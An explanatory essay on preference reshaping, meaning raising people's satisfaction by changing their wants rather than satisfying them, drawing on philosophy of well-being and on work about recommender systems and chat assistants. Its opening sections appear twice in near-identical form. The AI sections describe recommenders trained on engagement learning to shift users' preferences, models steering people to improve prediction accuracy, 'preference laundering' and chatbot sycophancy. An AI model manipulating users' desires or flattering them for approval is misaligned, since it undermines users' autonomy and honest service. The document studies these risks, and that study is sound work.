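# Making people content by reshaping their desires instead of satisfying them

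## Two ways to raise satisfaction

A person becomes more satisfied either by getting what they want or by coming to want something they already have or can easily get. In 1890, the American psychologist William James defined self-esteem as success divided by "pretensions", meaning what a person has set out to be or do, so it rises when success grows or pretensions shrink (reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology). The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that hunter-gatherers were well off because they wanted little. He wrote that people can satisfy their wants easily "either by producing much or desiring little".

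James and Sahlins were mostly describing people who gave up wants of their own accord or never had many. The case is harder to judge when someone else, such as a government, an employer or an advertiser, changes people's wants and gains by it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same worry about software that learns from its users' clicks and ratings, since it can score well both by giving people what they want and by changing what they want.

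### The trip and the puzzle books

Suppose a provider has 100 units to spend on ten people, each of whom wants a trip that costs 50, so it can send only two of them. Suppose it can also make a person want a puzzle book instead of the trip. The change costs 4 per person and a book costs 1, so the provider can satisfy all ten people for 50 units and have 50 left.

| Plan | Units spent | People who have what they now want | People who have what they wanted at the start |
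|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten puzzle books | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| One trip, nine puzzle books | 95 | 10 | 1 |

If the provider surveys people afterwards on whether they have what they want, the puzzle-book plan scores ten out of ten and the trips score two. The trips score higher if the plans are judged by what people wanted at the start, but the survey comes after their wants have changed, when nobody would still report a missing trip. The mixed plan in the last row also scores ten, and a provider that considered both costs and survey scores would cancel its one remaining trip.

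Eight of the ten would have stayed at home under the trip plan anyway, still wanting to travel, so they arguably came out ahead with a puzzle book. The other two lost a trip they would have taken. All ten lost the want itself and whatever it was connected to, which for one of them might have been the hope of seeing a sister abroad. A count of satisfied people leaves out these losses and how unevenly they fall.

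The result doesn't depend much on the exact prices. The provider could pay 32 units to change each person's mind, eight times the price in the example, and 99 units would still satisfy three people instead of two. The example does assume that the change works reliably and lasts, and that the provider knows its price. How closely any real system meets these assumptions is an empirical question.

### Preferences, desires and scores

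A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry describes it as a subjective comparison, unlike notions such as "is desired", which concern one thing at a time. A desire, or want, is an attitude towards one thing. In the opening example of the encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009) entry, Nora desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep thinking about it until she has some. She can do all of this without having compared tea with coffee.

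A mild intervention might change a person's preference without removing the desire, so that they still want the trip but want the puzzle book more. The provider in the example removes the desire altogether. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note the distinction psychologists make between the two words but use "preference" for any mental process that produces liking or disliking.

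*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the standard view that a desire is satisfied if and only if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Institutions can't check this directly for millions of people, so they use a satisfaction measure, which is any score taken as evidence that people have what they want. Psychologists who study happiness usually rely on self-reports and daily questionnaires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Online platforms look at what people click, play, buy or rate. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have largely replaced ratings with behavioural data, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do.

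Preference reshaping means raising someone's satisfaction by changing what they want instead of supplying what they wanted. Not all preference change is reshaping in this sense. Children stop wanting to be astronauts, and new parents acquire wants they never had before. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue from a large body of psychology that people build their preferences through interaction with tools, media and one another, so any system that structures interaction influences those preferences to some extent. If they are right, influence alone doesn't make something reshaping; that depends on where the gain in satisfaction comes from. Kanwal and Tran mention a casual listener whom a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns into an obsessed fan. The site supplied an existing want if it simply found music that suited the taste she already had, but it reshaped her wants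 if her enjoyment comes from a taste the weekend produced. The two cases could look identical from the outside. People can also reshape their own desires without planning to, like the fox in the fable who calls the grapes sour once he finds he cannot reach them.

### Cheaper, easier, more predictable

A provider might want people's wants to be cheaper to meet, easier to meet, or their behaviour to be easier to predict. Writers on this subject often treat these three aims as one.

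Puzzle books beat trips because they take fewer resources: they cost 1, while trips cost 50. A supplier who sells things may well have the opposite interest, since expensive desires can be profitable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a hypothetical system that gradually shifts its users' wishes in commercially or politically valuable directions while they believe it is serving them.

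## Two ways to raise satisfaction

A person becomes more satisfied either by getting what they want or by coming to want something they already have or can easily get. In an 1890 chapter reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology, the American psychologist William James defined self-esteem as success divided by "pretensions", meaning what a person has set out to be or do. Self-esteem therefore grows when success rises or pretensions shrink. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers were well off because they wanted little. He wrote that people can easily satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little".

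James and Sahlins were mostly describing people who gave up wants voluntarily or never had many. Cases are harder to judge when someone else, such as a government, an employer or an advertiser, changes people's wants and benefits from the change. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same concern about software that learns from its users' clicks and ratings, because it can score well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

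### The trip and the puzzle books

Suppose a provider has 100 units to spend on ten people, each of whom wants a trip that costs 50. It can send two of them. Suppose it can also make a person stop wanting the trip and start wanting puzzle books. The change costs 4 per person and a book costs 1, so the provider can satisfy all ten for 50 units.

| Plan | Units spent | People who have what they now want | People who have what they wanted at the start |
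|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten puzzle books | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| One trip, nine puzzle books | 95 | 10 | 1 |

If the provider surveys people afterwards on whether they have what they want, the puzzle-book plan scores ten out of ten and the two trips score two. Judged by what people wanted at the start, the two trips score higher. But the survey takes place after the puzzle-book plan has changed what people want, so nobody reports a missing trip. The mixed plan in the last row also scores ten, and a provider that watched its costs as well as its survey score would cancel that plan's one remaining trip.

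The ten people do not lose equally. Eight of them would have stayed at home under the trip plan. Without the puzzle books they would have had an unsatisfied want, so they are arguably better off. The other two lost a trip they would have taken. All ten lost the want itself and whatever was tied to it, such as one person's hope of seeing a sister abroad. A count of satisfied people does not measure any of these effects.

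The result doesn't depend much on the exact prices. The provider could pay 32 units to change each person's mind, eight times as much, and still satisfy three people instead of two, for a total of 99 units. The example does assume that the change works reliably and lasts, and that the provider knows its price. How closely any real system meets these assumptions is an empirical question.

### Preferences, desires and scores

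A preference ranks one option above another, whereas a desire, or want, is an attitude towards one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry draws this distinction between preferences, which it describes as subjective comparisons, and notions such as "is desired". In the example that opens the encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009) entry, Nora desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep coming back to the idea until she has some. She can do all this without having compared tea with coffee.

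The difference between a preference and a desire matters because a provider can change either one. A mild intervention might change only the preference, so that a person still wants the trip but wants the puzzle book more. The provider in the example removes the desire altogether. The literature uses the two words more loosely. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that psychologists distinguish them, but use "preference" for any mental process that produces liking or disliking.

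On the standard view, which Heathwood (2014) sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is satisfied when the person gets the thing desired, whether or not they feel fulfilled. Nobody can observe this directly for millions of people, so institutions use a satisfaction measure, meaning any score that someone takes as evidence that people have what they want. Psychologists who study happiness usually rely on self-reports and daily questionnaires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Online platforms look at what people click, play, buy or rate. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely dropped ratings in favour of behaviour, because ratings are worse at predicting what people will do.

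Preference reshaping means raising someone's satisfaction by changing what they want instead of supplying what they wanted. Many preference changes fall outside this definition, as when children stop wanting to be astronauts or new parents acquire wants they never had before. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues from a large body of psychology that people build their preferences through interaction with tools, media and one another, so no system that structures interaction is neutral. If that is right, influence alone is not enough to identify reshaping, which has to be identified by where the gain in satisfaction comes from. The paper mentions a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. The site supplied what she wanted if it found music that suited her existing taste, but it reshaped her wants if her enjoyment comes from a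 taste that the weekend produced. Her listening record might look the same in both cases. Reshaping also doesn't need a planner, since the fox in the fable does it to himself when he calls the grapes sour after finding he can't reach them.

### Cheaper, easier, more predictable

A provider that reshapes people's desires might aim for wants that are cheaper to meet, wants that are easier to meet, or behaviour that is easier to predict. People often conflate these three aims when they discuss reshaping.

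Encouraging a desire for puzzle books rather than trips saves resources, because puzzle books take 1 unit of resources and trips take 50. A seller may have the opposite interest, since expensive desires can be profitable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts its users' wishes in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them.

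A desire is easy when it is likely to be satisfied. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper on theories of well-being, compares a desire to go to Mars with a desire to take up woodworking. The would-be woodworker is far more likely to end up satisfied. Ease and cheapness usually go together, but not always. Someone who wants one particular out-of-print puzzle book may find it impossible to get, even though it would cost little. A traveller who would be happy in any luxury hotel can find one in almost any city, but the stay will be expensive.

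Most of the AI literature is about making people easier to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the worry as systems gaining by moving users towards states that are easier to satisfy. That summary draws on *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which suggests two reasons why some preferences are easier for a content feed to satisfy. There may be more material for them, or they may be stronger, since a keen fan engages more than a lukewarm viewer. The paper's model represents a user's tastes as a list of numbers and values an item by multiplying those numbers by the item's features and adding up the results. Tripling the strength of a taste therefore makes the same video worth three times as much, although the feed has supplied nothing new.

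Making people predictable is different from making them content, because a person can be predictably miserable. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, define prediction error in the ordinary way, as the actual outcome minus the predicted one. Statisticians normally reduce this error by improving the prediction, but a platform that can influence its users could instead change the outcome. Their extreme case is a stress-reduction app whose makers want to help the users at highest risk. A platform that cared only about accurate risk scores could improve their accuracy by making the people with high scores more stressed. Shmueli and Tafti analyze what is possible and give no evidence that any platform has done this.

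Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the same idea a general form. They split a model's error after release into two parts:

error after release = error on people as they were + change in error caused by the release

Learning what people are like reduces the left-hand part of the sum, and steering them makes the right-hand part negative. If a model would have been wrong about 20 users in 100 as they behaved last month, but is wrong about only 12 after its recommendations have changed their behavior, steering accounts for the other 8. The sum doesn't measure whether those 8 users are more satisfied.

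A person can be easy to satisfy without being predictable. Someone who would enjoy any of a hundred puzzle books is very easy to satisfy, but nobody can say which one they will pick up. The two are understandably confused, because a feed can often satisfy a predictable user easily by picking the item that user will click. Shmueli and Tafti quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable".

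### Pleasure, deception and flattery

A provider who wants a high survey score has other ways to get one that leave people's wants alone.

Drugs and electrodes that stimulate the brain's reward system are known to cause pleasure directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A person waiting for a trip may have a delightful afternoon if she is given one of these, and may report the highest satisfaction on a survey, but she still wants the trip and still has not had it. Some philosophers think that desire is itself a matter of pleasure, in the sense that someone who wants a trip is disposed to take pleasure in apparently having it, whereas the pleasure from an electrode has nothing to do with trips.

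The provider could deceive the would-be traveller by putting her in a perfect simulator. If she believes she has been abroad, she will report that she got what she wanted. This is a small version of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person likes. Most people recoil from it, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives their main reason, which is that they want to do things in the actual world and not just seem to do them. *The Desire Machine* describes the reverse case, in which imaginary neurosurgery leaves the world as it is and makes the patient desire everything that actually happens. A rough test for telling the two cases apart is whether the person would still have what they want after learning the whole truth. The simulator's customer would discover an unmet want, whereas the reshaped puzzle-lover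 may be angry about what the provider did to him but would still have the book he wants. The test is less clear when the provider reshapes desires by lying, as when it claims that the resort has flooded and people lose interest in going. Learning the truth might then bring the old want back.

Or it could flatter her by saying that her travel plans are the most imaginative it has ever seen. She leaves pleased and gives five stars. If this works, it does so by appealing to a liking for praise that she already had, and her desire for the trip is unchanged. AI researchers call this habit in chatbots sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' accounts of it, and one suggests how flattery might begin to reshape desires: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." That is one person's description, not a measured change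 in preferences, but it does point to a real difference between enjoying praise on one occasion and coming, over some months, to want praise instead of advice.

### How the software learns

A recommender system is software that selects items for each user from a large stock, such as the next video or the order of posts in a feed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes the usual aim as engagement or time spent. In the set-up Carroll and colleagues study, the system shows a short list, the user picks something, and the system uses the history of lists and picks to make the next list. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which here is the rule that turns that history into the next list.

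The reward function is the rule that scores each outcome. For the provider with the trips, it might give one point for every person who reports having what they want. Designers write this rule or have the system learn it from data, and anything they leave out of it doesn't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues point out, for example, that a system judged by the standard engagement scores could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well, provided the user stayed engaged.

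Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against such a score. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. If changing people raises the score, and the system happens to try actions that change them, training will favour those actions even if no one told the system to change people.

Whether a recommender learns to reshape desires depends partly on its horizon, the number of future steps that training takes into account. Suppose a feed earns 1 point each day it shows a travel film to a viewer who likes them. If it shows her puzzle videos instead, it earns nothing for four days while she gets used to them, then 3 points a day. A myopic system, which counts only the present step, will show the travel film every time. The two choices tie at 6 points over six days, but the puzzle videos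 earn more over longer periods, 9 points to 7 over seven days and 18 to 10 over ten. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic but that training for long-term engagement was a growing trend. They also warned that myopic systems can still push users in bad directions, though training doesn't reward them for planning ahead.

Chat assistants learn much of their manner from human feedback. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Because the reward is predicted approval, an answer that gave people what they asked for can receive the same score as one that persuaded them to want something else.

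## Whether meeting a newly created desire benefits anyone

The would-be traveller who now wants a puzzle book, and has one, has got what she wants. Many philosophers think that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. If they are right, the provider who changed her mind seems to have done her a favour. The argument has three premises:

1. Satisfying people's desires benefits them.
2. Reshaping leaves a person with more satisfied desires.
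3. The origin of a desire makes no difference to the benefit of satisfying it.

It follows that reshaping a person's desires benefits them, but the provider could still wrong them by doing so. Similarly, a surgeon who operates successfully on a patient who refused the operation both benefits and wrongs the patient.

### Satisfying desires and making satisfied desires

The premise that satisfying people's desires benefits them has two readings. It might be good for people to get what they already want, or to have as many satisfied desires as possible, including new ones. The argument depends on the broader reading. The political philosopher Brian Barry drew this distinction in 1989, and Dietz calls the narrower view reactive and the broader one proactive in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (2023). Barry was answering John Rawls, who had objected that anyone who measures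 well-being by satisfied desires must be ready to drop their loyalties whenever new ones promise a higher total. Barry thought this objection was fair against the proactive view, but found the reactive view more plausible.

Ordinary kindness often looks proactive. Someone who introduces a friend to a dish she comes to love gives her a new desire and the means to satisfy it, and she seems better off. Dietz adds that a newborn baby has no desires about the distant future, yet death deprives the baby of a great deal. Proactive theorists, unlike reactive theorists, can explain this by the desires the baby would have formed and satisfied.

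Reshaping leaves only some people with more satisfied desires. The eight who would have stayed at home wanting a trip gain one, but the two who would have travelled have one satisfied desire either way, and the new one may be weaker. Many people also prefer that nobody tamper with their wants, and reshaping would frustrate this meta-preference. Zinke replies in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a thorough reshaper would change the meta-preference first, leaving nothing to frustrate when changing the want.

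She then considers an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that, like the neurosurgery in *The Desire Machine*, makes a person want only what is already true, and want it as strongly as possible. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person will passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. The machine would satisfy people as completely as possible, so on the proactive view everyone should plug in. Zinke finds this hard to accept, though she thinks reshaping desires is sometimes right. For example, parents whose daughter sings terribly and longs to be a pop star might do well to interest her in painting.

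Zinke considers a rule that would separate the two cases: satisfy existing preferences first, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, the provider would use all 100 units on two trips and have nothing left to change the other eight people's preferences. She objects that someone who cares only about the total amount of satisfaction has no reason to put existing preferences first. That priority would need a separate justification, such as respect for people's autonomy.

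### The addictive drug

In the best-known case against the proactive view, Derek Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug (*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, 1984). From then on she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if she can't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives her ample supplies, so she satisfies the desire at once every morning and spends the rest of the day as she always did.

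Parfit calls a theory summative if it assigns a positive number to each satisfied desire and a negative number to each frustrated one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Suppose satisfying the morning desire adds 10 and frustrating her wish not to be an addict subtracts 3. She gains 7 points a day, or 2,555 a year, so on a summative theory Parfit has made her life much better. He finds this implausible, and most readers have agreed with him.

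Some desires matter even though the person would prefer not to have them, so the natural fix of ignoring all such desires fails. Someone in severe pain intensely wants it to stop, and would certainly prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, the pain would not be bad for them.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict already considered her mornings when she decided she would rather live without the drug, so they don't count a second time. Global preferences also let him reject another result of adding up satisfied desires. An endless life with a few small pleasures each day would eventually contain more satisfied desire than fifty superb years, because the fifty years contain only a finite amount, but Parfit would still prefer the fifty years.

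Heathwood defends the summative theory in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, know that she is getting it, go on wanting it while it happens, and feel no pleasure at all. Parfit himself describes pleasures as experiences people want while having them, which implies that the injection is pleasant. If so, the habit is much like drinking coffee every day, and it is hard to see what is bad about it. A summative theorist could also deny that the joyless addict's desire counts. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and the addict may only be disposed to inject.

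It isn't clear which preferences count as global, since the addict can also consider this morning's injection as a whole. It also isn't obvious that global preferences should always override local ones. Heathwood describes someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. He thinks that if they can't get rid of the aversion, they are still better off with the pleasures.

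A more serious problem arises if someone reshapes the global preferences as well. Parfit's solution relies on the addict preferring a life without the drug whether or not he injects her. Suppose the drug also makes her glad, looking over her whole life, that she is an addict. She would then approve of whichever life she got. Parfit discusses a mild version of this problem, in which he would be glad of his choice whether he spent the evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*. He answers by comparing how glad he would be in each case. By that standard, if the woman would be glad of a drug-free life to degree 5 and of an addicted life to degree 9, addiction is better for her. Anyone who could control how glad she would be of a given life could therefore make almost any life count as the best one for her.

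### New desires as debts

Perhaps the origin of a desire does matter. The philosopher Connie Rosati, whom Dietz discusses, argues that what is good for a person has to suit her, whereas hypnosis or brain surgery changes her to suit the thing. But a desire is hard to disregard once somebody has it. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but a friend who now gives her the book surely does. So does a friend who knows what the hypnotist is planning and orders the book the day before. This is a problem for reactive theorists, because if the book adds something to her life, the hypnosis and the book together seem to leave her better off than she would be with neither.

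If acquiring an unsatisfied desire is a loss, satisfying it only makes up for that loss, so creating a desire and then meeting it brings no net benefit. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, compares creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling the debit. It is good to give water to a thirsty person, but people don't make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. They do take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, which Singer explains by their existing desire for pleasure. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a closely related view, antifrustrationism, which holds that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. He asks whether we would do a woman called Kate any favour by painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving her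 a pill that makes her want it red.

The table below applies both methods of counting to one would-be traveller. Her desire for the trip has a strength of 10, and her new desire for a puzzle book has a strength of 6. The summative column counts only the desires she ends up with.

| What the provider does | Summative total | Debit model, if debts lapse when the desire goes | Debit model, if debts remain |
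|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the trip | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Removes the desire for the trip | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Replaces it with a satisfied desire for a puzzle book | +6 | 0 | −10 |

Under the debit model, the provider gets no credit for the puzzle book. But if a debt lapses when the desire is removed, removing the desire for the trip is worth as much as paying for the trip. If removal alone costs the same 4 units as the original change, a provider who wanted only to minimise frustration could skip the books and clear all ten debts for 40 units. Antifrustrationism counts against creating wants, but it can also favour deleting frustrated wants that people already have.

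Singer's model seems to require that the debt created by an unsatisfied desire remain even after the desire is gone. He uses the model to explain why creating a new person doesn't make up for killing someone who wants to go on living, and killing removes that desire. On his view, deleting a hopeless desire might still be an improvement if each further year of frustration adds to the debt.

Singer points out that the model also implies it would be better if none of us had been born, because nobody satisfies all their desires and so every life would end with a debt. Few people accept this conclusion. Singer avoids it by adding a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, love and knowledge. In a reply to critics published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he also agrees that credits can outweigh debits.

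McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, thinks the model fails even for ordinary lives, because it implies that satisfying a desire can at best bring a person back to zero. He considers thirst a misleading example. Most people want water only on the condition that they are going to stay alive, whereas other desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, give them a reason to stay alive. Everyone starts life without desires of this second sort and has to acquire them. McMahan argues that if acquiring and satisfying them did people no good, satisfying preferences could never make a life worth living. But he thinks new desires improve a person's life only if the person keeps a high degree of psychological continuity, which limits how far his defence applies to reshaping.

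### Desires that change over time

Whether a debt outlasts its desire is part of a wider question about when desires count. Some desires plainly stop counting once they are gone. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses desires that Parfit called "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". A wish for ice cream this afternoon is usually like this, because few people want ice cream when they no longer feel like it. But someone who meets a sick stranger on a train and wants him to recover doesn't want this only while the wish lasts. The traveller's hope of seeing her sister looks more like the wish for the stranger's recovery.

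If unconditional past desires count, reshaping leaves them unsatisfied for good. Parfit noted that a theory that counts them may have to give desires more weight the longer a person had them, and he suspected this was a weakness. On such a theory, a woman who wanted to emigrate for thirty years and is now happily settled at home would suffer a large permanent loss.

Heathwood instead judges each possible life by the desires the person would have while living it. He tests this view on a case in which a billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, among people you have no wish to know, with a career that doesn't interest you. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and you would have far more satisfied desires than if you had refused. Heathwood concludes that you would be better off accepting, though he says that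 he wouldn't accept the offer himself and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

Judging the new life by your present desires avoids his conclusion, but it has the odd implication that a person with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would gain nothing by trying it, even if she would love it. The standard also changes with the choice people make, so the billionaire's offer is bad for those who refuse it and good for those who accept.

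*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends refusing to have one's desires replaced. It adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a happily married philosopher and mountain biker could take a pill that would make him abandon his spouse, friends and work to read about science all day, with greater satisfaction overall. If he refuses, the desires the pill would create never exist, so no desire is frustrated, whereas taking it goes against desires he already has. This is a good reason to refuse the pill, but the same reasoning gives nobody a reason to try the new cuisine unless they already have a general wish to find food they like.

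Preferences can also change so that no choice pleases the person who makes it. In *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?*, Bykvist (2010) considers someone who will prefer to be unmarried if she marries and married if she doesn't. If the better life is always the one she prefers, each life is better than the other. Bykvist (2013) resolves this by separating what is good for her from what she prefers. Suppose she would favour her married life to degree 6 and her unmarried life to degree 4. Marriage is then better for her, although once married she would rather be single. McKerlie (2007) agrees with the broad idea that prudence recommends creating whichever future self would have the higher well-being. Applied to the complacency pill, this idea favours taking it.

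Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise based on a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each outcome. Suppose the traveller values the trip at 10 now and would still do so later if nobody changed her. She values the puzzle book at 0 now, but her reshaped future self would value it at 12. The trip scores 10, and the puzzle book scores 12 times the weight given to her future self, so the book scores higher only if that self gets more than five-sixths of the weight. The provider can still raise the book's score by making the new desire stronger, but the more weight her present self gets, the stronger that desire must be for the book to outscore the trip.

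Dale Dorsey accepts that reshaping can leave people equally well off but denies that this gives them a reason to choose it. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last remaining tests, or a pill that will make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks the pill would be a mistake, because the desire that would justify taking it exists only if she takes it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, replies with a case in which a little more thought, instead of a pill, would make Faith prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking, which is hard to believe. Heathwood has a point about benefit, since people's different reactions to the two cases suggest that some of the unease about the pill concerns the method, not how well off Faith ends up.

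Other desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a version in which a person's good is what she would want now if she foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every option. This favours the astronaut, since that is what Faith wants now. It also helps when a provider has changed people's wants by lying, such as by claiming that the resort has flooded. This approach helps less if the ideal desires are those she would have after reshaping, because a new desire need not rest on a mistake. The puzzle-lover may know all about the trip, the books and what the provider did to him, and still want the books. Parfit cites Rawls's imagined man who knows he could do valuable mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Sidgwick eventually required desires to be in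 harmony with reason, which brings in a judgement about what is worth wanting.

### Hedonism and objective lists

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. If the traveller enjoys her puzzle book as much as she would have enjoyed the trip, and doesn't miss the trip, a hedonist sees no loss. Her old desire can't make her unhappy once it's gone, and hedonists don't think leaving it unsatisfied is bad in itself. A hedonistic utilitarian, who judges acts by the total pleasure they produce, would see nothing wrong with reshaping her desires and would recommend it wherever it was the easiest way to make people happy. The utilitarian could still object that puzzle books are less fun than travel. But by the same reasoning, hedonists have little basis for objecting to putting the traveller in a perfect simulator.

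Hedonists disagree about whether Parfit's drug benefits the addict. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, the drug provides none and so doesn't benefit her. But if a pleasure is any experience that a person wants while having it, she gets a strong one every morning.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the bad things include manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty. On this view, if the provider manipulated the ten people, it harmed all of them, even if none of them ever minds. The two who would have travelled also lost whatever good the trip would have brought, such as time with a sister. But this view can also support reshaping desires. A teacher who gets a bored pupil to love mathematics has done him good, even if the pupil would have been just as satisfied playing video games.

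Parfit also describes a theory that combines the two approaches, which holds that what is good for people is to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to. On this view, a new desire can benefit someone who already has something worthwhile but does not want it, as when a man who has always had good friends starts to care about them. A passion for the day the last dinosaur died would add nothing. The puzzle books are a less clear case, because whether the eight people who would never have travelled gained anything depends on how worthwhile it is to solve puzzles.

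## Adaptive preferences: Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

People often lose a desire because they can't have what they want. The standard example is the fox who called the grapes sour. In the version of the fable by the seventeenth-century French poet La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes out of reach at the top of a trellis and dismisses them as too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox did better to say this than to complain.

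In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, these utilitarians should see no loss in keeping him away from them. Elster answers that the fox thinks so only because he believes he will never get any, which makes it hard to justify keeping him away by appealing to his preferences.

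### Elster's definition

Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation, and the preferences it produces adaptive preferences. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and ceasing to want them relieves the tension. People don't intend this to happen and usually don't notice it. Elster distinguishes the process from several similar ones, both in the book and in an earlier version of the chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982).

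The fox is a slightly awkward example. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that the fox is wrong to think the grapes are sour. In a cleaner case, he would know they were sweet and stop wanting them. Elster treats mistakes of this kind as wishful thinking or rationalisation, which change how a person sees the situation but not their values. Someone who misses a promotion might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is rationalisation, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference.

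Both thoughts are comforting at first, but they can have opposite effects later. A study of American soldiers in the 1940s found that they were more frustrated about promotion in the services where it was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to the excessive hopes that frequent promotions gave soldiers. Elster suggests instead that soldiers stop wanting promotion where it is rare and start wanting it again once it becomes common enough.

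### Changing one's own desires

People can also set out to change their wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and has no general objection to it. Unlike the fox, a person who sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and works on his desires is acting on a meta-preference.

Elster thinks adaptation and deliberate character planning may also differ in their results. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could have, whereas someone who plans the change can aim for exactly what is available. Adaptation also usually makes people think less of the option they can't have, while character planning makes them value the available one more. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might use character planning and cultivate the good points of the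 woman who accepted him.

Suppose the fox values grapes at 8 and blackberries, which he can reach, at 5. He will prefer blackberries if grapes fall to 3 or if blackberries rise to 9. The ranking is the same either way, but he gets 5 from his blackberries in the first case and 9 in the second. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, accepts that Elster may be right about this but notes that the difference is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Someone who knew only which fruit the fox preferred couldn't tell which change had occurred. Elster agrees that one generally has to look at how the want came about.

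Elster also became less confident about how much people can do by planning. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he says that he had earlier been too enthusiastic in applying the idea of choosing one's character, and that there is hubris in thinking one can be master of one's soul.

### Learning, precommitment and manipulation

A farm labourer who would rather stay in the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster tells the two apart by asking what would happen if he moved back. If he has learned something, he should still prefer the city, but if he has adapted, his old preference should return. This is only a rough test, because some addictions are also irreversible and people can unlearn things.

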